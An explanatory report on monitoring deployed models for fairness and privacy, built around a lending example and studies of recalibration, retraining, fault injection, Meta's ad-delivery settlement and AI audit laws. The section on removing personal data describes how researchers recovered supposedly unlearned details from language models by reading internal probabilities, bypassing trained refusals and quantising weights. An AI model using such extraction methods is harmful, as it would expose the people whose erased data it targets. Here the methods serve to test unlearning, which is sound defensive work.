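| Earlier shield, same plan repeated each period | 0.036 | 24 |
| Earlier shield that takes past periods into account | 0.072 | 6 |

The comparison favours the energy shield because its target was a long-run gap of at most 0.075, while the limit for the others was 0.15. The energy shield's short-term guarantee is also weaker, since it keeps the gap within the limit with high probability rather than with certainty.

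### Changing the cutoff

Most models produce a score, and the operator approves everyone above a cutoff. A lender can close the gap in approval rates by lowering group B's cutoff. To equalise error rates instead, the lender would have to know who repaid.

In *KAISEN*'s synthetic data, separate cutoffs reduced the gap in error rates between insurance groups in all 48 runs, and the average gap fell from 0.51 to 0.22. Narla, whose CUSUM test appears earlier, tried an automatic version on real data. It reduced the demographic parity gap in nine of the 14 combinations of model and dataset that started with a gap above 0.2, but increased it in three of the four that started below 0.05.

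The five failures among the large gaps were measurement problems. Narla had defined the gap as the difference between the most and least favoured groups, however small those groups were. The criminal justice test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single decision could determine the result. When he left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, four failures became successes.

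The fifth involved a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees and can fit its training records almost perfectly. Narla had chosen the cutoffs using those records, where the model's scores were unrealistically good. Choosing the cutoffs using records the model had not seen reversed the result.

| Data and model | Gap before and after, first measurement | Gap before and after, with the check |
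|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 |
| Criminal justice, random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.202 → 0.163 |
| Income, logistic regression | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.301 → 0.114 |
| Income, gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.302 → 0.078 |
| School grades, random forest | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.235 → 0.007 |

The evidence that cutoffs harm nearly fair models is weaker. It comes from two lending datasets, and one of the three increases was only 0.001, from 0.018 to 0.019. The largest, from 0.009 to 0.031, would still be within the lender's tolerance. The results for large gaps also overlap, since five of the 14 combinations use the same law school records.

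A correction can narrow the gap between groups while treating everyone worse. In Narla's consumer lending data, one model had flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After the correction, the rates were almost equal, but the model flagged about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from under 4%. Only 20% defaulted. Part of this increase came from the software's rule for choosing cutoffs, which differed from the original model's, so the fairness constraint may not be the main cause.

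Corrected cutoffs can also go out of date, because the shifts in repayment that Asiaee and Aryan describe can reopen a gap in approvals.

A legally safer option is to lower the cutoff on one type of loan for all applicants. Suppose the lender relaxes its standard for home improvement loans, and approvals rise from 40% to 50% in group A and from 30% to 42% in group B. The total gap falls from 0.10 to about 0.08. This takes 54 extra loans a week, 40 of them to group A, whereas a separate cutoff for group B would cut the gap to 0.05 with ten extra loans. The lender must also be able to afford the extra defaults.

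### Recalibrating, and the Veterans Affairs study

Recalibration leaves the model in place and corrects the probabilities it produces. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, to recent outcomes:

corrected probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

Changing *b* raises or lowers every prediction, and changing *a* spreads them out or moves them closer together. The method needs far less data than retraining, but the lender has outcomes only for people it approved.

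More accurate probabilities don't necessarily narrow the gap between groups. When *KAISEN* recalibrated each group separately, calibration improved in 33 of 48 runs, but the gap in error rates shrank in only 19 and grew in 28. At the lender, if a large employer of group B closed, an accurate recalibration would lower B's predicted repayment rates and so widen the approval gap.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tracked recalibrated models across 1,739,666 surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. They trained three models on data from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then checked the models' performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

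One copy of each model stayed unchanged. A monitor on the other copy used ADWIN to track calibration errors across all patients. When the errors grew, a statistical procedure selected the mildest option that worked, either keeping the model as it was or applying one of three kinds of recalibration. It recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Nobody retrained the models, and the procedure did not use race or sex.

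The table gives each initial gap between women and men and the direction it moved, because the paper shows the later gaps in graphs. Calibration error is the average distance between predicted and observed risk.

| Model and measure | Gap in 2013 | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy | 0.096 | Widened | Stayed near its original size |
| Mortality, accuracy | 0.125 | Widened | Widened less |
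| Pneumonia, accuracy | 0.090 | Widened | Widened at about the same rate |
| Pneumonia, calibration error | 0.004 | Narrowed | Stayed stable, ending wider than without updates |
| Readmission, calibration error | 0.004 | Narrowed | Tended to be wider than without updates in later years, but not significantly |

The pneumonia model shows that updates can improve predictions for most patients and still widen the gap between groups. Without updates, the model's calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap between them. The updates helped men more, which restored the original difference. Men accounted for about 91% of cases, so their results largely determined the figure that triggered and guided each update. Whether restoring the gap was harmful is debatable, since it had narrowed because predictions for men got worse.

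The clearest change by race was also in the pneumonia model, whose accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updating the model raised accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened.

Accuracy was a poor guide to harm for the readmission model. At the start, the model was about 10 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but the share of readmissions it caught was 14 points lower for women. Women had fewer readmissions, so the model could be right more often by flagging fewer of them. Updating the model later restored its overall accuracy but reduced the share of readmissions it caught to below the original level. A hospital that cared most about missed cases might have preferred the old version.

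Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons, although they used a stricter significance level. The study is still good evidence that an update triggered by overall performance can widen or narrow a gap.

### Retraining on new or reweighted data

Retraining can fix problems that recalibration can't, such as an input that has come to mean something different for group B. The operator can also change how much each past case counts. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, give each training case this weight:

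weight = 1 ÷ (the group's share of all cases with the same outcome)

Suppose group B supplied 20% of the lender's past borrowers who repaid and 40% of those who defaulted. Each B borrower who repaid then gets a weight of 5, and each who defaulted gets 2.5. For group A the weights are 1.25 and 1.67. Both groups now have the same total weight within each outcome, so the model learns from data in which they appear to repay equally often. If their actual repayment rates differ, the model will overestimate one group's chance of repaying and underestimate the other's.

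Another method, adversarial training, adds a second model that tries to guess each person's group from the main model's output. Training penalises the main model whenever the guess succeeds:

total loss = prediction loss − λ × the second model's loss

A larger λ hides group membership better but usually lowers accuracy more. With either method, the lender uses group data only during training, and the finished model applies one rule to everyone. This carries less legal risk than separate cutoffs, though a court could still object to a model that its developers deliberately adjusted by race.

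Hossain and colleagues report that, on the records of 303 heart patients, reweighting cut the gap between men's and women's rates of predicted disease from 0.31 to 0.04, while accuracy fell from 88% to 86%. Error rates for men and women had been equal before the correction, which suggests that the original gap reflected a real difference in how common the disease was in each group. The reported 0.04 is hard to explain because, by the formula at the start of this account, a model that accurate with nearly equal error rates should still have had a gap of roughly 0.2 on the same patients.

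### How a model's own decisions can entrench bias

A lender learns about repayment only from the people it approves. Suppose it lends to people new to their address only if at least 70% of such borrowers in the latest training data repaid. In one training period, 40 of these borrowers come from group A and 10 from group B. The true repayment rate is 80% in both groups.

By chance, the measured rate falls below 70% about 4% of the time for group A but 12% of the time for group B, because a rate measured from ten borrowers is much noisier. If only six of B's ten borrowers repay, the retrained model estimates a 60% repayment rate and refuses everyone of this type in group B. The lender then gets no new repayment data on them, so the estimate stays at 60% however many times the lender retrains the model. If the estimate had been too high, retraining would have corrected it, because the lender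 would have kept lending and seen the defaults.

The applicants can change too. In the lending model used in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and being refused leaves it unchanged. Creditworthy borrowers in group B who are refused loans therefore can't earn the higher scores they need to qualify later.

Similar feedback loops occur outside lending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof that a predictive-policing model can start unbiased and become badly biased, because its predictions determine where police make the arrests it is next trained on. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) warns that feedback can keep bias going even when the operator applies a fairness correction.

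The lender can weaken the feedback loop by recording refused applicants' outcomes as unknown instead of counting them as defaults. It can also approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, so that it keeps observing outcomes for every type of applicant.

### Changing what the model predicts

None of these remedies helps much if the model predicts the wrong thing. Suppose the lender's model predicts profit, and group B tends to ask for smaller loans, which earn less interest. The model will reject creditworthy borrowers because their loans are small, and retraining it on newer profit figures will produce the same result. Predicting repayment instead would remove this cause of rejections without using anyone's group membership.

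This is the slowest remedy because the lender has to agree on a new goal, assemble past records of it and choose new cutoffs. The lender may also earn less. But this remedy is probably the easiest to defend in court, since the new rule applies equally to everyone and has a business reason.

### A release test for every update

Some systems retrain automatically. Hossain and colleagues' software starts retraining when input drift over 30 days passes a limit, and blocks any new model whose rates of positive predictions or errors differ between groups by more than 0.05. The block is sensible, but in the test on 303 heart patients it relied on only about 60 patients' records. Even with equal numbers of men and women, a gap measured on 60 people has a 95% margin of error of about 0.25, so the check could easily block a fair model or release an unfair one.

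Given the Veterans Affairs results and the risk of feedback, an alarm should never put a retrained model into use without a test for each group. The lender could use this one:

1. **Reserve fresh cases.** Nobody may have used them to train the model, choose its cutoffs or decide on an earlier release.
2. **Set the rules in advance.** These include the measures, the smallest group to test, the reduction required and the largest loss any group may suffer.
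3. **Run the current and new models on the same cases.** Include the launch version too, or a series of small increases could each pass while the total grows.
4. **Report each group's own rates.** The new model passes only if the gap clearly shrinks and no group loses more than the rules allow.
5. **Treat "too little data" as a reason for human review.** It doesn't count as a pass.
6. **Introduce the model gradually.** It could first run without deciding anything, then decide a small share of applications.
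7. **Set a new baseline.** The lender restarts its CUSUM at zero and measures how much the new model's gap varies from week to week.

Running both models on the same cases makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose four weeks of applications include 800 from group B. The new model approves 64 people whom the current one refused and refuses 16 whom it approved, so B's approval rate rises from 50% to 56%. The 95% margin of error on that rise is about 2 percentage points, compared with about 5 if each model were run on a separate sample of 800.

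Even so, the test can show that the gap shrank long before it can show that the gap is acceptable. If group A's rate stays at 60%, the new gap is estimated at 0.04 with a margin of error of 0.04, so the true gap could still exceed the tolerance of 0.05. Showing that a true gap of 0.04 is below the tolerance would take about 40 weeks of applications. The lender may reasonably release the better model and use the monitor to check whether the gap is acceptable.

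When the lender compares models, it should also keep the sign of the gap, which shows which group is ahead. In an example from Ceross and Zhu, the old model treats two groups alike and the new one has a gap of five percentage points. If an audit ignores the sign, chance differences make the old model appear to have a gap of about two points, so the measured increase averages three points instead of five.

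Updating a model can also narrow the average gap between groups while raising one group's error rate. In census data on employment, Ceross and Zhu found that updating reduced the average gap in false positive rates by 0.69 percentage points, even though the false positive rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. When they weighted each record by the number of people it represented, the gap grew by 0.53 points instead.

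Many tests will be inconclusive. In the simulations described at the start, the more cautious of two statistical methods produced a conclusive result in 81 of 2,000 audits, and three of those results were wrong. The other method produced 419 conclusive results, but 43 were wrong, including 13 that showed a reduction that had not happened. A lender under pressure to close an alarm will be tempted to use the second method, which is a good reason to choose the method in advance.

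The tolerance stays at 0.05, measured from zero, even with the new baseline. If the lender treated the new model's gap of 0.04 as normal and allowed another 0.05, the gap could reach 0.09 without triggering an alarm. The lender can't test error rates until it has repayment data, so it should treat the release as provisional for the first year.

### Removing personal data from a model

When a language model has memorised someone's data, the operator has three main options:

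| Method | Speed | Is the data still in the model? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Hours | Yes | Reworded text can get past it |
| Machine unlearning | Hours to days | Possibly | Success is hard to verify |
| Deletion and full retraining | Days for a small model, months for the largest | No, if every copy is gone | Cost |

A filter is the right first step because it can stop a known leak the same day, but it does not protect against anyone who has a copy of the model and can run it unfiltered. Full retraining is the most reliable option, but the operator has to find every duplicate and paraphrase of the data being removed. Retraining a lender's credit model may take only minutes, but the developer of a large language model could not afford to retrain it for each person who requests erasure under the GDPR.

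Machine unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting the existing model. Most train it to do worse on the data it should forget while keeping its performance on a sample of other data. Hu, Tian and colleagues tested five of these methods in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026). They invented 400 people with birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers, trained two language models to memorise the details, and then tried to remove some of them.

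Several deletion methods appeared to work when the models were tested with ordinary questions. After one method, the model answered questions about the deleted postcodes with nonsense, but Hu and colleagues recovered nearly 97% of those postcodes from its internal probabilities. Another method, which taught the model to decline to answer, scored 82% for forgetting birth years under ordinary questioning but 3% once the test bypassed the refusals. A third resisted recovery better but had removed less data. A model retrained without the deleted data revealed essentially nothing under the same test, which shows that the recovered details came from the supposedly cleaned models.

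These tests required full access to the model, so the danger is greatest for models that anyone can download. Recovery would be much harder for someone who can only send questions to a company's chatbot. The models had also memorised every invented detail perfectly, which real models rarely do.

Unlearning can also fail without an attacker. Operators often store a model's numbers with 4 bits each instead of 16 to make it cheaper to run, and the rounding can reverse the small changes that unlearning made. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) found that 4-bit storage brought back unlearned content in models that had passed their checks at 16 bits, while 8-bit storage did not. None of the seven methods they evaluated combined thorough forgetting, a useful model and resistance to rounding.

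Newer methods are designed to prevent this. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites earlier findings of up to 83% recovery and proposes a method that makes each change large enough to survive the rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that after 4-bit compression, the score for word-for-word memorisation with its method stayed below 1 on books but rose from about 1 to 6 on news articles. The type of data may also matter, since Hu and colleagues recovered little of their invented personal data through compression alone.

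Unlearning therefore needs its own release test, run on the compressed model that people will use. The best comparison is a model trained without the deleted data. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) recommends giving both models the same small amount of related training. If the unlearned model recovers the deleted facts faster, it probably still holds traces of them. An operator that can't train a second model could at least check whether the unlearned model responds differently to the deleted records than to invented records it was never trained on.

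The lender would filter the leaked details at once, delete them from its stored conversations and leave them out of the chatbot's next quarterly retraining. Because it retrains by adjusting a supplier's model, it should start again from the supplier's original version. Continuing from its own last version would carry the memorised details forward.

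## Checking the monitor, from inside and outside

A broken data feed or an alarm threshold set too high can stop a monitor from raising alarms without anyone noticing. The lender can test for this through fault injection, which means creating violations of a known size and counting how many the monitor detects.

### Planting a gap

The lender uses a copy of its decision log, so the test affects no applicants:

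1. Shuffle the group labels among each week's applicants. The gap is now zero on average, whatever the model did.
2. From a chosen week onwards, turn one in six of group B's approvals into refusals. This lowers its approval rate from 60% to 50%.
3. Run the altered log through the whole monitoring system, including the step that sends an alarm to a person.
4. Repeat with other starting weeks and other gaps, including no gap and a gap of exactly 0.05.
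5. Record the share of violations detected, the delay and the number of false alarms.

If the monitor catches 95 of 100 planted gaps, its true detection rate is probably between 89% and 98%. Catching 20 of 20 is weaker evidence, because a monitor that misses one in eight would still catch all 20 about 7% of the time.

The planted gap has to enter the system before the step that estimates each applicant's group. In the earlier example, labelling errors of 20% shrank a true gap of 0.10 to a measured gap of 0.044. The lender's CUSUM would take about two years, on average, to raise an alarm for a gap that small. A test that altered the log after the labelling step would miss this problem, and the monitor would appear to work well.

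Random refusals are easy to plant but not very realistic. The lender should also imitate faults that could happen in practice, for example by blanking the employment records of 30% of group B's applicants and running those applications through a copy of the model. This shows whether the fault would open a gap, and whether the input tests or the gap alarm would detect it first.

If the analysts on duty don't know about the test, it also measures how quickly they respond. But anyone who can suspend the model needs to know, or the lender might shut the model down over an invented violation.

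### Planting a leak

To test a privacy monitor, the lender can invent a customer and insert her details into replies addressed to a test account. The replies should include forms that scanners handle badly, such as numbers written as words, partial account numbers and text in Hindi. A single overall score can hide a serious weakness. For example, a scanner that catches 178 of 180 ordinary card numbers but only 8 of 20 written as words still detects 93% overall.

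For an agent, the lender can plant a fact in one document and ask the agent to write a message to someone who shouldn't learn that fact. If the agent leaves the fact out, this tests the agent but not the monitor, so the lender also needs some ready-made messages that include the fact.

Measuring false alarms takes many more examples. If the scanner flags 10 of 10,000 harmless replies, its actual false alarm rate could be from 0.05% to 0.18%. For a chatbot that sends a million replies a day, that means about 500 to 1,800 false alarms a day.

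The lender can also send one planted leak through the live system every day. If no alarm arrives, staff know within a day that the scanner has stopped. This is especially useful for monitors that let messages through when they fail.

### What to report beside a clean result

A result of "no violation found" means little unless the reader knows which violations the monitor could have detected. The table gives the smallest constant gap that would have set off the lender's CUSUM alarm at least 95% of the time at its usual threshold. The figures are approximate and assume the running total started at zero.

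| Period without an alarm | Smallest gap the monitor would almost certainly have found |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.12 |
| 13 weeks | 0.08 |
| 52 weeks | 0.06 |

A month can pass without alerts even when the gap is 0.10, twice the tolerance. Even a year without alerts is weak evidence that no gap opened last week. For privacy, the report could give the scanner's detection rate for each type of planted data and the number of tests used to measure it.

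An operator that tests its own monitor chooses the tests and decides whether to publish the results. The longest public record of an outside party testing an operator's monitor concerns Meta's housing advertisements.

### The settlement over Meta's housing ads

In June 2022 the US government alleged that Meta's system for delivering housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other protected attributes, in violation of the Fair Housing Act (Justice Department page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*). Meta settled within a week. It paid $115,054, the Act's maximum civil penalty at the time, and stopped offering housing advertisers a tool called Special Ad Audience. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts who sees an ad while the ad is running.

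An advertiser can choose a balanced audience and still reach an unbalanced one, because Meta's software decides which of the eligible people see the ad. The VRS tries to keep the two audiences similar:

1. It samples the eligible audience, meaning people who fit the advertiser's criteria and saw any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. It calculates each group's share of all the ads those people saw.
2. It calculates each group's share of the times this particular ad appeared (its impressions).
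3. It measures the distance between the two sets of shares, which the settlement calls the variance.
4. It raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the shares closer together.

The distance is:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|

If men and women each account for half of the eligible audience's impressions, but 60% of this ad's impressions go to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. To remove it, one in ten of the ad's impressions would have to move from women to men.

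Each time a person is about to see an ad, Meta holds an auction, and the ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the person responds + quality score

Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 2, a 3% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.02. Its total value is 0.08, so it loses to a rival ad worth 0.085. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.2, the value rises to 0.092 and the ad wins.

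The part of the VRS that chooses the direction of the change uses the latest variance figure and a numerical summary of the viewer, but doesn't receive anyone's race or sex. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race with BISG, assigning a person to a group when the probability exceeds 50%. It then adds differential privacy noise to the group counts.

### What Guidehouse verified

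Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for coverage, the share of housing ads with a variance of at most 10%, or at most 5%. Every four months, a reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checked whether Meta had met the targets. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, and the Justice Department consented to the choice.

The table gives Guidehouse's first results and those it verified for the last four months of 2023, for ads with at least 300 impressions.

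| Measure | Target, January–April | Coverage | Target, September–December | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.8% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 58.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, including a separate set for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. But even at the end of 2023, the targets allowed almost one ad in five to exceed a variance of 10% for race.

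Guidehouse calculated coverage from totals that Meta had supplied for each ad, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. The match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not its impression counts.

The tests on synthetic data were more revealing because Guidehouse could compare Meta's output with a known answer, much as the lender does with planted gaps. When Meta processed the same data for invented ads 30 times, the privacy noise cut average coverage at the 5% threshold from 54.2% to 32.9%. For one ad, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% across the 30 runs. The noise made Meta look worse on average, so it doesn't cast doubt on the passes. But a single noisy reading is very weak evidence of whether that ad reached a balanced audience.

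The synthetic tests also led Meta to a fault in its live system. Meta normally requested a sample of 6,000 eligible users per ad, but in late 2023 about one sample in ten contained less than 75% of the users requested. The sampling software should raise an alert when more than 1% of requests in a day fall that short, but Meta found the fault while following up Guidehouse's tests.

Guidehouse estimated the effect and concluded that Meta would still have met its targets. It considered a sample of 385 users large enough because that gives a 5% margin of error on a group's share. That margin is as wide as the stricter variance threshold, so the measurement for an individual ad could easily have been wrong. With 6,000 users, the margin is about 1.3%.

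### What outside researchers found

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined both the settlement's terms and the system itself in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They argue that Meta could meet the terms without giving more people access to housing ads.

The variance is calculated from impressions rather than people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has equal shares for men and women. Coverage weights every ad equally, whether it had a thousand impressions or a million. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, used by the researchers as a stand-in for housing ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. Meta could therefore meet a coverage target of 81% while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The terms allow this, but the calculation doesn't show whether Meta did it. Meta can also reduce the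 variance by showing an ad less often to the group that sees it most, without showing it more to anyone else.

To test the system, Imana and colleagues ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turns on the VRS, and once without the label. Advertisers must label real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for hair products, golf, universities, insurance and financial services. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. Meta doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers built audiences from North Carolina voter records, with Black voters from some areas and white voters from others, and inferred race from where each ad appeared.

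The VRS did what the settlement required across 36 pairs. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance exceeded 10% without the VRS and fell below 10% with it, including 15 pairs where it fell below 5%. Even without the VRS, the variance for sex was below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs.

Imana and colleagues couldn't see the eligible shares that Meta used, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads with the VRS turned on. This is partly circular, since it assumes that the system hits its target on average. A separate check supports the estimates of 42% Black and 58% white, since the accounts that Meta matched to the voter lists were 43% Black and 57% white.

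The VRS improved balance, but it also reduced the number of people reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, the number of people reached fell in both groups.

Meta says it also applies the VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement didn't cover. Imana and colleagues found that it had much less effect on those ads than on housing ads. The hair product ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black without the VRS, 43% to 44% when the ad was labelled as housing, and 55% to 60% when it was labelled as employment or credit. This comparison used only one ad and three audiences, so it is weaker evidence than the main test, but it suggests that a company's voluntary extension of a safeguard needs its own check.

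As an alternative, Imana and colleagues divided the $20 equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate campaign for each. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group for the same money. They suggest that Meta could divide budgets this way for advertisers. But spending a fixed amount on each race uses group membership more openly than the VRS does, so it could raise the same legal problem as separate cutoffs for loan applicants.

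Oversight under the settlement was due to end in June 2026. The Justice Department's case page lists five Guidehouse reports, the last revised in December 2024, but the page was last updated in January 2025, so it can't show whether Meta kept the system after June 2026. An outsider could check by repeating the paired ads. The original 36 pairs cost at most $1,440 in advertising and needed only an ordinary advertiser's access. If labelling an ad as housing no longer changed who saw it, the likely explanation would be that Meta had switched off or weakened the system.

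### Who is in a position to check

Guidehouse and the academic researchers learned different things because they had different access. Guidehouse had totals for every housing ad but ran no ads of its own and received no data on costs. Imana and colleagues could measure cost and reach, but only for their own small campaigns. Meta didn't tell either group how much noise it added for privacy, so anyone who found a discrepancy would have struggled to tell whether noise had caused it.

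| Who checks | What they can see | Independence | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own staff | Potentially everything, every day | Low, unless they report outside the product team | To fix problems early, but also to avoid bad news |
| A contracted reviewer | What the contract or settlement provides | Partial, since the operator usually pays | To protect its reputation and keep the client |
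| A regulator | What the law lets it demand | High from the operator, but not from politics | To enforce current priorities, with limited staff |
| Outside researchers | Public records and the answers to their own tests | High, unless the operator funds them or can cut off access | To publish, which favours striking findings |

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that "evaluation" may be a better word than "audit" when a product team examines its own system. He also points out that an audit only produces information, and someone else has to act on it. Operators can dispute a finding by attacking its methods, so outsiders need strong evidence as well as independence.

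These checks work best together. The operator can watch every decision, a reviewer can test the operator's software on cases with known answers, and researchers can ask questions the contract left out. Public data helps researchers work without the operator's cooperation, as when FairMon's developers analysed content moderation data from an EU database.

### New York City's yearly audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly audits of hiring tools, relies on outside auditors and publicity. The city has enforced it since July 2023. Auditors calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but the law sets no passing score.

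A yearly figure can hide a recent change. Suppose the lender's gap is zero for 40 weeks and 0.10 for the last 12. Over the whole year, the gap is only 0.023 and the impact ratio is 0.96, so an auditor would see little cause for concern. The lender's CUSUM would typically have raised an alarm about three weeks after the gap appeared.

However, a year of data is better for small groups. For a subgroup with 20 applicants a week, the margin of error on the gap falls from 0.22 in a single week to about 0.03 over a year. An auditor can also question whether the employer is measuring the right thing, which a monitor can't do.

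The evidence on compliance is poor. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and they don't have to say so if they decide it doesn't.

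In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These findings are better evidence about enforcement than about how often to audit. A law requiring continuous monitoring could fail the same way if companies decided whether it applied to them and officials rarely checked.

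### California's laws on AI auditors

California has started to regulate the auditors themselves. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, both of which are now law.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the text of the first. By January 1, 2029, the state's Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors. From that date, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit", which examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. They must follow these rules, among others:

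- They can't audit a company if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count.
- They can't audit systems or controls that they materially helped to design or run.
- They can't assign anyone who held a responsible job in the area under audit at that company in the previous 12 months.
- They must report anything within the audit's scope that they didn't assess, and any material gaps in their evidence or access.
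- They must keep the records behind their results for at least 10 years.

The rule on gaps in access is probably the most useful one for readers of an audit, although the auditor has to give the report only to the company. The law is weaker on job offers. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

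The second law, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), gives the same agency until January 1, 2028, to take steps toward selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary.

Neither law makes the lender commission an audit. Illinois, however, requires the largest AI developers to undergo independent audits every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that California's laws are a first step towards a system where more audits are required or expected.

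According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills. The Alliance's objection has some merit, because registered auditors must follow widely recognised standards only where suitable ones exist. But waiting for those standards would leave buyers with little help in judging an auditor's independence.

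### What an auditor can establish from answers alone

An independent auditor may still have no access to the model's code or training data. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, studied how many queries such an auditor needs. Their auditor submits one case at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each answer, the auditor calculates:

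Λ = ln(likelihood of the answers under the best-fitting gap above the tolerance ÷ likelihood under the best-fitting gap within it)

A positive Λ favours a violation and a negative one favours compliance. The auditor reports a violation when Λ reaches 2.77 and compliance when it falls to −1.56. If the auditor reaches 4,000 queries or runs out of test cases first, the result is inconclusive.

If the lender approves 60% of applications from one group and 50% from the other, and the tolerance is 0.05, an auditor would typically need about 1,100 applications from each group to report a violation.

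Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested models that predict income from US census data, comparing men and women with the same tolerance of 0.05. The auditor saw only the model's yes-or-no answers in some tests, and its probability scores or logits in others. Logits are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. The table gives the average number of queries for a gap in favourable predictions.

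| Dataset | True gap | Answers only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Community Survey | 0.092 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult | 0.172 | 191 | 94 | 77 |

The size of the gap mattered even more than access. With access only to answers, the auditor always found the 0.172 gap, but a quarter of its audits of the 0.092 gap ended without a result.

For equal opportunity, the auditor could use only people whose income really was high. Two models had gaps of 0.075 and 0.082, both above the tolerance, but 80% and 70% of the audits were inconclusive. Giving the auditor scores or logits didn't reliably help. Tests that use them also compare their averages instead of decisions, so they can't show directly that the gap in decisions is too large.

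Pitsiorlas and colleagues compared this method with an audit that always uses every available query, up to 4,000. The full audit was right at least 95% of the time, but the comparison favored it because, for equal opportunity in the Adult data, it used every available case and so recalculated the figure that defined the right answer.

The two stopping limits also come from a simpler test and don't guarantee a particular error rate here. In one setting, the auditor wrongly reported a violation in 2 of 20 runs. An auditor who needs a firm limit on false accusations could use the betting method instead. With any method, the result applies only to the cases the auditor submitted, which may not resemble real applicants.

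### When the owner updates the model during an audit

Pitsiorlas and colleagues assume that the model stays fixed, but a real audit can take long enough for the owner to change it. Suppose an auditor sends the lender's model 200 applications a day for 11 days, and the lender updates the model halfway through. If the gap falls from 0.14 to 0.02, the auditor will measure about 0.08, which matches neither version's gap, and might report a violation the lender has already corrected. If the gap rises from 0.02 to 0.14, the same average will understate the current problem.

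The simplest protection is for the owner to supply a frozen copy or label every answer with the model's version. If the owner does neither, the auditor can resend some earlier applications. For a model that always gives the same answer to the same application, resending 150 of them has a 95% chance of revealing an update that changed 2% of decisions. If any answer changes, the model is different, and the auditor should start a new count for the new version. The changed answer doesn't show whether the gap has moved.

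An owner could also recognise the auditor's queries and answer them with a fairer model than the one real applicants face. Resending those queries wouldn't expose this, because the substitute model would give consistent answers. The auditor would need decisions from outside the test. For example, 150 recent loan applicants could share their decision letters, and the auditor could resubmit their applications. If some of the answers differed and the lender had not updated its model, the lender would have to explain the difference.
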